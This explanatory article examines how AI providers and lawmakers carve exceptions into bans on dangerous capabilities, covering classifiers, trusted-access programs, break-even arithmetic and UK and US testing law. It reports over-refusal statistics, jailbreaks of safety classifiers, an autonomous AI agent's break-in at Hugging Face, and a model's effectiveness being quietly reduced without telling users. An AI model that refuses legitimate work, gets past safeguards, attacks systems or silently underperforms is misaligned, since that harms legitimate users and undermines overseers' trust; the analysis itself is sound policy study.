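# Exceptions for Legitimate Users in Bans on Dangerous AI Capabilities

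## Why broad bans catch legitimate users

Governments and AI companies control some dangerous uses of AI by banning a capability outright. A ban might forbid an AI system to clone a real person's voice, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw in someone's software) or give detailed advice on pathogens and toxins. These bans stop some people who would do harm, but they also stop people who need the same capability for their health or their work. An exception, or carve-out, is a rule that allows what the ban otherwise forbids for named people, purposes or activities. An exception can be written in a sentence, but making it work is harder because someone has to check who qualifies, and the AI system then has to behave differently only for those people.

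A patient with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles, including those of speech, may want a synthetic copy of their own voice, built from recordings, to read out typed sentences once they can no longer talk. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Woman Made Her AI Voice Clone Say 'Arse.'* (2025), a law blog's excerpt from MIT Technology Review, describes two people in a similar position, Joyce Esser in the UK and Jules Rodriguez in Miami. Both have forms of motor neuron disease, the group of illnesses that includes ALS, and both recreated their old voices with a tool from ElevenLabs. More than a thousand people with speech difficulties had used the tool since ElevenLabs made it free to them, according to another excerpt from the magazine in Human Progress' *Motor neuron diseases took their voices. AI is bringing them back*. Someone also used ElevenLabs' technology to fake Joe Biden's voice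 in a robocall to New Hampshire voters in January 2024. The company banned the account responsible and changed its policy on impersonating public figures, according to GZERO Media's *Hello, yes, this is Scott's AI voice speaking*.

A security analyst has a more urgent problem. Intruders are inside the company's network, and the analyst has captured some of their malware and wants an AI model to explain what it does.

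The last of the three is a biologist or doctor with a question about a toxin. The doctor may have a poisoned patient, and the biologist may be looking for a drug. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), by Claude developer Anthropic, gives a historical example. To develop captopril, a treatment for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and the same pharmacology would be useful to a poisoner.

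All three requests are dual-use: they can serve benefit or harm, and the request alone does not show which.

### Why the ban covers the capability

A ban on bad intent would catch none of these people, but nobody can reliably tell intent from a request alone. A criminal court can infer it afterwards from months of evidence, whereas an AI system has to answer within seconds, usually with only the text. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", a request that could come from someone about to patch a flaw or someone about to exploit it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how a piece of malware keeps its foothold on a machine, which defenders ask in order to remove the malware and attackers ask, in identical words, in order to copy it.

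Legitimate users can tell a model that their work is permitted, for example by writing "I'm on the blue team" (security slang for the defenders). This is an authorization claim, and attackers can make it just as easily because nobody verifies it. Campbell and colleagues studied 2,390 requests from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 21.8% of requests that contained an authorization claim and 11.6% of those without one. When the researchers reworded the first group to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claim itself caused much of the difference. The models dated from 2024, and current ones may behave differently. Even with better training, a model could not tell an honest claim from a false one by the text alone. That requires a credential,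 which is proof of identity or permission that someone checks outside the conversation, such as a passport or a business registration.

Even a company that examines an account closely may not learn what its owner intends. Anthropic cut off a group of researchers in 2026 over activity that resembled bioweapons research. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* stresses that the company did not know whether they meant harm, though it had evidence that they had hidden their location and obscured the purpose of their work.

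When the possible harm is large enough, a provider can justify a broad ban even if almost every request it blocks is legitimate. Suppose that one biology request in a million comes from someone seriously trying to build a weapon. A provider that blocks all million wrongly blocks 999,999 requests to prevent one attempt. It can still defend that choice if the attempt might have killed thousands and each wrongly blocked request delayed someone by a few minutes. Anthropic reasoned roughly this way when it launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. It says it knew the block would frustrate legitimate users, and chose it because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

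That defence depends on refusals being a minor inconvenience, which they are not for an analyst responding to a break-in. It also depends on the attacker having no other source of help. If a freely downloadable model gives the same help, a block hinders only the defender. Anthropic says Fable 5 could give a malicious actor biology capabilities they could not find anywhere else. This is the developer's own assessment, but if it is right, the case for a broad ban is much stronger for designing pathogens than for reading malware.

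Broad rules are also easier to enforce, because software can check the topic of every request, while checking people takes staff, documents and time. A crude rule can also get a product out sooner. Anthropic said the alternative to a very broad biology block was to hold Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months. On that account, biologists were restricted so that other people could have early access, which may have been reasonable for the public as a whole but was still bad for biologists.

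A safeguard produces a false positive when it blocks a legitimate request and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. Making a given safeguard stricter or looser reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Developers of high-risk systems therefore often deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Reducing both kinds of error requires a safeguard that is better at distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind its biology block in more detail and retrained the system on them, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its own tests. It reports that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research content.

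A broad ban can block legitimate users and still miss dangerous ones. Wintermute (2026) tested 16 combinations of AI model and supporting software on 61 routine biology tasks, adapted from published research, and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a biosecurity hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones, and many combinations refused the routine tasks at least as often as the hazardous ones. The hazardous tasks were a hard test because they were built to look like ordinary research, and a safeguard that fails it may still stop a clumsy attacker. But a capable attacker will disguise requests in the same way, which an honest biologist has no reason to do.

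### Four places a ban can sit

If a ban is in a statute, an exception exists only if the text contains one or lets an agency grant one. Governments can also act fast under powers they already hold. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, after receiving reports of a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) that worked on Fable's cyber protections. Such a control withholds the whole model from the people it covers, whatever they wanted it for. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* notes that the government has since lifted the controls on Mythos 5.

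Besides the law, users must follow the company's usage policy, a set of contract terms that the company can enforce by warning, limiting or suspending an account. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits making malware and probing systems without their owner's authorization, but exempts legal security research on systems the user owns or has permission to test. This exemption clearly covers the analyst. The policy's weapons section prohibits altering biological agents to make them deadlier or more transmissible and has no matching exemption for research, but the prohibition doesn't cover a doctor's question about how a toxin acts.

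A ban can also be part of the model itself. Developers train models to refuse certain kinds of request, wholly or in part. OpenAI, for example, trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal passwords and access keys. The model writes these refusals as ordinary text, and the behavior behind them is spread throughout the model, so a company cannot remove one part of it for one customer.

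A safety classifier can also enforce a ban. This is a smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and blocks those it judges to be in a banned area. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that the model's own refusals come back as standard text, while the classifier's carry a machine-readable refusal code. Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback* lists the categories behind that code and acknowledges that benign cybersecurity work and beneficial life-science work can trigger them.

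When a classifier blocks a request, the system can fall back to a less capable model and return that model's answer. At launch, Fable 5 sent risky queries to the older Claude Opus 4.8. An Anthropic executive said in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected some legitimate work to be rerouted too. A weaker model may serve the doctor with the poisoned patient well, but the drug researcher is worse off. After the August update, Fable 5 still sent requests in toxicology, virology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

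Because the classifier is separate from the model, a company can loosen it for some customers without building a new model. This makes it the easiest technical level at which to grant an exception. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Many of the mistakes also seem to happen at the classifier. In Wintermute's tests, a filter run by the provider usually triggered the refusal before the model began to reason about the task.

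### An exception at one level, a block at another

A request is answered only if it passes every level, so an exception at one level doesn't help if another level blocks the request, as the security analyst's case shows.

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack run entirely by an autonomous AI agent, which got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the security team wanted to use AI models to reconstruct what had happened. They first tried leading commercial models. To do the analysis, they had to submit large volumes of the attacker's real commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

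Hugging Face's team was investigating a crime against its own company, on its own systems. A usage policy worded like Anthropic's would have allowed the work, but that permission made no difference because whatever blocked the work could not take it into account. Hugging Face did not name the providers or say whether a classifier or the models' own training was responsible. The team turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

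People have drawn different lessons from this. Forlini reports that David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Hugging Face's narrower reading fits the facts better. The incident shows that an open model was good enough to analyse an attack log, and that blocking such analysis therefore protected very little, but it is not evidence that open models match the best closed ones at the most dangerous tasks.

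A credential does not guarantee access for legitimate users. Anthropic now runs a program for vetted security professionals whose entry level covers incident response and malware analysis. But its guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, warns that approved users may still meet "some model refusals and classifier blocks for allowed security work". On most of Anthropic's products, approval has no effect until the customer's administrator turns on access.

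Small error rates add up when a request must pass several safeguards. If a policy check, a trained model and a classifier each let through 90% of legitimate requests, and their mistakes were independent, only about 73% would pass all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Their mistakes probably overlap, since the same alarming words set off more than one safeguard, so the figure would be between 73% and 90%. Someone who drafts an exception for one safeguard controls only part of the result, because the others can still block the request.

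Joyce Esser faced a cruder version of the problem when ElevenLabs, which had given her a cloned voice, warned her about sentences containing "arse" and "knickers". According to VICE's *Disabled Woman’s AI Voice Clone Was Banned*, a company representative told her that it would dismiss the warning, but ElevenLabs banned her the next day. It later reinstated her account. The company's rules on who could have a cloned voice had worked as intended, but it banned her under a separate rule about language.

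### From uniform refusals to trusted access

The 2024 models that Campbell and colleagues studied could not verify who was asking, so the student defenders faced the same safeguards as everyone else. In 2026 the leading developers began trusted access programs, which give vetted users a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI started a pilot for cybersecurity in February. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, along with a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a move away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who gets to use them. Anthropic also began in April, giving its strongest model to a small group of organizations. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing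 the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced plans for wider access. By October its cyber program had three access tiers with different entry conditions, and individuals could apply for the lowest. Both companies also have programs for the life sciences. According to OpenAI's *Life science research special access program*, its program is open only to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, which excludes biologists working alone.

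## Deciding how wide a ban should be

Before a provider can make exceptions to a ban, it has to decide what the ban covers. It sorts requests into those it blocks for everyone, those it blocks unless the user has a credential, and those it answers for anyone. Exceptions apply only to the second group, and the provider chooses how large that group is.

Anthropic has published categories of this kind for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers. The classifiers block help for everyone with ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, and writing or improving malware, because the help benefits attackers far more than defenders. By default, they also block exploit development and penetration testing (attacking a client's system, with permission, to find its weak points). Security professionals do this work every day, but Anthropic expects to keep blocking it "until we have better controls to limit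 access to known good actors". Anyone may ask for help with secure coding, installing patches, responding to an incident or taking malware apart to see how it works.

Under these rules the analyst with the captured malware needs no exception, and a block would be a mistake. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it bans outright, such as evading detection software, but it bans them anyway because they can do so much harm. It says it isn't very worried about low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and expects to allow many such requests, but the classifiers still block a large fraction of them as a safety margin.

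### The break-even rule

All of these decisions weigh the good that an answer does for legitimate users against the harm it does in the wrong hands. Let p be the chance that the person behind a request is malicious, B the benefit of answering a legitimate requester, and H the net harm of answering a malicious one. On average, answering gains (1 − p)B and costs pH. It is worthwhile when the gain is larger, which rearranges to:

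p/(1 − p) < B/H

The left side is the odds that the requester is malicious. If those odds are 1 to 1,000, answering is worthwhile as long as answering a malicious requester does less than 1,000 times as much harm as answering a legitimate one does good.

H counts only the harm that the attacker could not have done with other tools. Anthropic applies the same idea to software flaws. It wants Fable 5 to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find, while still letting defenders use it to find easier ones. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before any other tool did would have been serious in December 2021. The same jailbreak today would score zero on the company's proposed severity scale, because every scanner already detects the flaw. A ban can therefore become too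 wide as other tools catch up, even if the model does not change.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a provider receives 1,000,000 requests on a dangerous subject, and 100 of them are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, so it flags 95 malicious requests and 19,998 legitimate ones. If answering a malicious request causes harm H on average, and answering a legitimate one brings benefit B, then blocking every flagged request prevents 95H of harm and gives up 19,998B of benefit. Blocking is therefore worthwhile only if H is more than about 210 times B (19,998 ÷ 95).

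The classifier is quite accurate, but more than 99% of the requests it blocks are legitimate because malicious requests are so rare.

Now suppose the provider checks everyone who makes a flagged request, and the check passes 90% of legitimate requesters and 5% of malicious ones. On average, about 17,998 legitimate requests and 4.75 malicious ones pass. Blocking these approved people as well would be justified only if H exceeded about 3,790 times B.

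| Group | Malicious | Legitimate | Blocking pays if H exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 9,999 × B |
| Not flagged | 5 | 979,902 | about 196,000 × B |
| Flagged | 95 | 19,998 | about 210 × B |
| Flagged, passed the check | 4.75 | 17,998 | about 3,790 × B |
| Flagged, failed the check | 90.25 | 2,000 | about 22 × B |

The last two rows determine the provider's policy for flagged requests. If H is below 22 times B, the provider should answer all of them, even those from people who failed the check. If H is above 3,790 times B, it should block all of them, even those from people who passed. In between, it should block by default and make an exception for approved users.

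If H is 1,000 times B, a provider without a check should block everything the classifier flags. A provider with a check can answer nearly 18,000 legitimate requests while also answering about five malicious ones, for a net gain of roughly 13,000B. But a check can also justify more blocking. If H is 50 times B, a provider without a check should answer every flagged request, while a provider with one should block the people who fail it.

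The check raised the break-even by a factor of 18, the ratio of its pass rates for legitimate and malicious users (90 ÷ 5). Anyone judging a verification scheme should ask for that ratio. A scheme that passed 99% of legitimate users but also 50% of malicious ones would only about double the break-even.

The example overstates how many legitimate requests the check would let through, because many legitimate users will never apply. If only half of them did, the provider would approve about 9,000 instead of 18,000.

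A safety margin needs a separate calculation, because a provider that looks only at the average break-even will make the margin too wide. Suppose the provider widens its classifier to catch 97% of malicious requests, and the false positive rate rises from 2% to 5%. The classifier now flags 97 malicious requests and 49,995 legitimate ones, so the average break-even ratio of H to B is about 515, which may look acceptable. But the widening catches only two more malicious requests and blocks 29,997 more legitimate ones, so it is worthwhile only if H exceeds about 15,000 times B.

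### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The example treats the 95% catch rate as fixed, but attackers change their requests when a classifier blocks them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it expected motivated adversaries because the model's help would be valuable to them. Outside testers in a bug bounty had found no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior) in over 1,000 hours, although the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. SC Media, a security trade publication, reports that another tester, Trajectory Labs, put an older Claude model behind Fable's safeguards and got it to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser after five days of repeated attempts with custom software.

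Five days of work will deter a bored teenager but probably not a criminal gang. If determined attackers cut the catch rate from 95% to 50%, the break-even in the example rises from 210 to 400, and the classifier still blocks as many legitimate users. The attackers who get past the classifier are also likely to be the most capable. An identity check has the same weakness, because a state or a criminal group can hire someone with real credentials.

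Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) treats adaptation by attackers as a reason for a wide margin. It argues that many jailbreaks are narrow and get an attacker only a little way past the classifier's boundary. If the boundary sits well short of the dangerous material, what the attacker gets is very unlikely to be harmful. On this argument, a margin is more useful than the few malicious requests it catches directly would suggest, and the figure of 15,000 above makes it look less useful than it is. However, a universal jailbreak would defeat a margin of any width.

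H is even harder to estimate. Suppose a wrongly blocked biology request costs a legitimate user $10 of time, and a biological attack would do $100 billion of damage. If answering one malicious request raises the chance of an attack by one in 100,000, H is $1 million, or 100,000 times B, and the provider in the example should block even approved users. If it raises the chance by one in a billion, H is $100, or 10 times B, and the provider should answer everyone. Nobody can estimate this increase with much confidence. For the worst biological harms, a provider can use the rule to work out how large an increase would justify a ban, but not how large the increase actually is. The rule is more useful for requests such as malware analysis, where attackers have other tools and H is probably modest.

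The rule also treats each request separately, but real requests come in sequences. An attacker can reword a blocked request and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, twenty attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success. But an attacker who needed ten different answers and got one try at each would almost certainly fail to get all ten. A provider therefore learns more by judging an account or a whole project than by judging single messages. Legitimate work also comes in sequences, and one false positive in the middle of a long task can prevent the user from finishing it.

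### Claude Fable 5's biology ban

Anthropic faced this decision in June 2026. Its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to bioweapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced malicious actors might seek help with risky research, and because models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, using the kind of virus that researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos 5 outperformed specialised protein models even though Anthropic had not trained it for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

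Fable 5 therefore launched with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic also gave its cybersecurity classifiers a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. It said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes the many people who never ask about biology, so a working biologist would have triggered them far more often.

Users complained that the ban also blocked basic biology. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* describes the over-blocking as a running joke and quotes one observer, who joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". It also reports that some sessions stopped mid-task.

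Anthropic defended the wide ban as the alternative to delaying the launch for everyone. Biologists lost little compared with a delay, because their questions still went to Opus 4.8. A launch with a precise classifier would have served them much better, but Anthropic did not yet have one. This is a good defence of a stopgap, but it gets weaker the longer the stopgap lasts, and a company whose other customers are happy has less reason to hurry to replace it.

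Anthropic replaced the stopgap after about two months. It rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate blocked content from allowed content, to describe the benign uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then retrained the classifier on new data based on the revised rules and tested it. This produced the 85% drop in biology fallbacks. People could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach them biology, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, which is awkward for the doctor with the poisoned patient, whose question is both clinical and toxicological.

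In August, Anthropic applied the 85% figure to biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, it applied the figure to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower claim that leaves out professional research. Neither claim covers how many more harmful requests now get through.

Even so, the revision is encouraging for anyone designing an exception. Most of the people it helped needed only a more precise definition of what the provider wanted to block, not a credential. A provider that writes this definition first has fewer people to verify, and those who remain, such as virologists and drug designers, are the ones for whom trusted access makes sense.

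### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic sells the same model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 describes them as two configurations with identical weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the November version. Anyone can use Fable, which has the full safeguards. Mythos goes to vetted users, and Anthropic relaxes the safeguards only in their field. At the June launch, for example, Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry blocks for selected biologists but leave the cybersecurity blocks on.

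The drawback of this arrangement is that the public model has all the dangerous capabilities, and only its safeguards keep users from accessing them. A jailbreak that fully defeated Fable's safeguards would make it equivalent to Mythos. A provider could instead try to train those capabilities out of the public model, but it would then need a separate model for its approved users.

Anthropic can also change what the ban covers between versions, as it did for cybersecurity in September. Fable 5.1 is allowed to find vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not to develop exploits for them. It is still barred from searching for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Attackers often have only the compiled version, while defenders usually have the source.

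Anthropic reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity after the update. It attributes part of the drop to the new permission to find vulnerabilities, so the figure reflects both a looser rule and a more accurate classifier. Fable 5.1 still blocks more purely defensive work than Claude Opus 5 because Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, the more capable model.

Outside pressure also affects how wide a ban is. While the June export controls kept Fable 5 off the market, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding more often. Anthropic's tests had found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the classifier probably prevented almost no net harm. By September the pressure came from customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*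 (2026) presents the adjusted safeguards, lower costs and new privacy protections as a response to their concerns.

A provider can also narrow a ban by limiting what users receive. Anthropic argues that the riskiest behavior occurs when people can steer a model directly, and that the risk is much lower if they get only a specific output such as a patch or a security alert. For example, its Claude Security product uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code and suggest patches, and any business on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it. Attackers can still sometimes work out an exploit from a patch.

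### Refusing, falling back or answering in part

How much a ban hurts legitimate users also depends on what they get when they are blocked. If the system falls back to a weaker model instead of refusing outright, legitimate users and attackers both get that model's answer rather than nothing. Anthropic chose fallback for Fable 5 because it considers an answer from Opus far better than a refusal, and it tells users when fallback happens.

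Falling back to a weaker model can lower the break-even in the worked example. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the weaker model gives a legitimate user 80% of the benefit and an attacker 10% of the harm. Each wrong block now loses only 0.2B of benefit, and each correct one still prevents 0.9H of harm, so the break-even falls from 210 to about 47. A provider with a good fallback can therefore justify a wider ban. But if the weaker model gives a drug researcher only 10% of the benefit, the break-even for requests like theirs is back at 210, which an average over all users would hide.

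The fallback model also has to be safe enough to answer the blocked questions, and different subjects may need different models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications now send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Businesses that connect their own software to the model have to set up the fallback themselves, and without one, a block can end the task. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where a safeguard intervened.

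A provider can also give a partial answer, with or without telling the user that it is partial. A partial answer that the provider discloses might suit the doctor, who needs to know how a toxin acts and how to treat the patient but not how to make the toxin. It would not help the penetration tester, who needs the exploit itself.

Fortune (2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Fable 5, it limited the model's effectiveness, without telling users, on requests about developing advanced AI models, and that it expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or make clear that it won't. Within days Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted the company to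 drop the restriction entirely.

The one advantage of secrecy is that an attacker who doesn't know about a block has less reason to try to get around it. But a legitimate user doesn't know either, and may act on the weakened answer. A security analyst could close an incident with the intruder still inside the network, and a doctor could treat a patient on incomplete advice. In such cases a secretly weakened answer is worse than a refusal, because a user who knows the model refused can look for help elsewhere.

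## Writing an exception into law

Anthropic took about two months to rewrite its biology ban. Legislatures rarely move that fast, and a person who misreads a criminal statute can go to prison, so a legal exception has to be closer to right from the start. The drafter must decide what determines whether the exception applies, and whether people need permission beforehand or may act first and defend themselves afterwards.

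### What an exception can turn on

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains several of the options. It creates an offence of making, possessing or supplying a program made or adapted to generate child sexual abuse images. Intelligence agency officers have a defence if they were doing their agency's work, and so do staff of Ofcom, the communications regulator, if they were doing its online safety work. These defences depend partly on who the person is, which a court can check from an employment record. But a drafter who lists the exempt people can easily forget some, such as independent researchers.

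The same offence has a defence for anyone who acted "for the purposes of the prevention, detection or investigation of crime". A purpose test like this covers people the drafter never thought of, but a court has to work out why the person acted.

An exception can also depend on an activity, such as testing software or keeping a therapist's records. Activities are easier to observe than motives, although many are dual-use. Other exceptions depend on the setting. US copyright law, for example, treats research on a device the researcher lawfully owns differently from research on somebody else's network.

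Consent is the natural test for an exception when the only person at risk is the one consenting. It covers a penetration tester whose client has agreed to the attack, and it is central to the rules on voice cloning. It doesn't work for pathogens, because nobody can consent on behalf of everyone an outbreak might infect.

### Permission beforehand

Under British law, making child sexual abuse material is a crime even for someone checking whether an AI model can produce it. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords that testers could be prosecuted for images they created during testing (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). Most companies therefore relied on indirect and imperfect methods, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*.

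The Protection of Children Act 1978 already offered a limited defence to people who could prove that they had to make an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A developer could have argued that this defence covered safety testing, but only in a criminal court. The developer would have had the burden of proof, and the charge could have ended a career even after an acquittal, so companies understandably avoided the risk.

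Section 111 of the 2026 Act lets people get permission beforehand instead of taking that risk. The Home Secretary or another Secretary of State first makes regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. The minister can then authorise particular people to test technology under conditions, and those people have a defence to a list of offences. The minister can change the conditions, charge fees, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The regulations can also make it an offence, punishable with a fine, to break the conditions.

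Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but section 111 only lets a minister make regulations. It protects nobody until a minister has made them and authorised someone. The official text still marks the new image-generator offence as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force.

The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* defends leaving so much to ministers on the grounds that testers and technology will change, and that a delay in authorising someone could leave a gap in testing. Parliament therefore votes on the regulations but not on each tester. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. AISI expects only a few organisations to qualify. It is helping to design rules to stop images leaking and to protect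 the wellbeing of the researchers who see them.

Ministry approval suits abuse imagery, where the output is itself harmful and few people have a good reason to produce it. It would work badly for ordinary security research, because thousands of people look for software flaws, often without knowing in advance where they will find one, and a ministry could not approve them all.

The scheme also allows for the fact that one act can break several laws, a problem that has blocked other exceptions. Ministers first proposed a power to authorise testing for child abuse imagery alone. They later widened it to include extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent, and advice on grooming (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*). Section 112 lists the relevant offences separately for England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, and ministers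 can amend the list.

A law that permits testing does not require anyone to test, and a developer that would rather not know what its model can do has no reason to apply for permission. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports calls for mandatory safeguards, and the children's charity NSPCC wants testing to be compulsory.

### Good faith in US hacking law

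American law mostly lets security researchers work without getting approval first. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 makes it unlawful to bypass a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Software is copyrighted, so a researcher who bypasses the lock on a car's computer to look for flaws may break copyright law even if they copy nothing for profit.

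Congress wrote permanent exemptions into the section, including one for security testing, but researchers found that exemption's conditions too uncertain to rely on. Congress also let the Librarian of Congress, who oversees the Copyright Office, grant temporary exemptions every three years on the recommendation of the office's head, the Register of Copyrights, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024) explains.

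The first broad exemption for security research came in 2015. It covered only certain kinds of device and did not protect a researcher who broke any other law in doing the research. The 2018 round removed the limit on devices, and the 2021 round removed the condition about other laws. The exemption now covers research on a lawfully acquired device, or on a system whose owner or operator has agreed. The researcher must be acting solely for good-faith security research, in an environment designed to avoid harm, and must use the results mainly to make such devices or their users safer.

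The exemption has therefore improved through use, partly because the three-year cycle let researchers come back and show which words had caused trouble. But the cycle also requires them to keep coming back. In October 2026 the Register announced that she would recommend renewing every existing exemption except one on repairing medical devices, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). If the Librarian agrees, the security research exemption will run until October 2030.

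The exemption still has two large gaps. Researchers may bypass a lock themselves, but separate rules restrict supplying others with tools to do so. The exemption also gives no defence under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking.

The CFAA has no exception for research, but the US Justice Department added something similar in May 2022 by changing its charging policy. It instructed prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research (*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*). Its definition of such research, which Legal News reprints, closely follows the copyright exemption. The researcher must work "in a manner designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public" and use the findings primarily to promote security or safety.

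Prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows both that the conduct was good-faith research and that the defendant intended it to be, according to *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. They must also consult the department's computer crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA, according to *DOJ Issues New Policy on CFAA Prosecutions*, by the law firm Alston & Bird. This means that people who know what security research looks like review the decision.

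A policy of this kind can spare a researcher a trial, which a defence in court cannot. But it covers only one department's conduct, so it does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing under the CFAA. A later attorney general could also withdraw it without asking Congress.

### The Copyright Office and AI red-teaming

In 2024 AI researchers asked for an exemption of their own. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults, and for an AI model this often involves getting around its safeguards. The original petition was for permission to do this to study bias in generative AI. Supporters, including the bug-bounty company HackerOne and a group of academics, wanted to add research into other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and synthetic content. They feared that the existing exemption would not cover such research, because a racist answer, for example, might not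 count as a security flaw.

Opponents called the request far too broad. Two groups that license copy protection for discs warned that it might cover Blu-ray players and televisions, because manufacturers were putting AI into them. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote letters stressing the value of the research. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reports that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, said it would support one for AI.

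In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register recommended refusing the requested exemption. She first narrowed the request to good-faith research on the trustworthiness of generative AI offered as an online service. She accepted that such research probably did not infringe copyright, but found that supporters had not met their burden of proving that section 1201 was what hindered it. The companies controlled access through accounts they could close, and the researchers' methods probably did not violate section 1201.

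The Librarian adopted her recommendations in full. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the office's general counsel said the refusal was about the scope of section 1201, not the policy behind the research.

The researchers were denied the exemption, but the reasoning behind the decision partly helped them. Alger (2024), in *US Copyright Office states common AI research does not violate DMCA*, reports that the office has since stated that common AI research techniques do not violate section 1201. However, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that breaking encryption, a less common technique, is probably still prohibited for AI research unrelated to security, and that researchers may still face liability under the CFAA.

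I think the Register was right about the cause, at least on the evidence she had.

An opponent's lawyer had pointed out that the office could not protect anyone from a claim for breach of contract, and companies could still have closed a researcher's account under an exemption. But the exemption would have removed one legal threat, and the supporters said that threat made the fear of losing an account worse.

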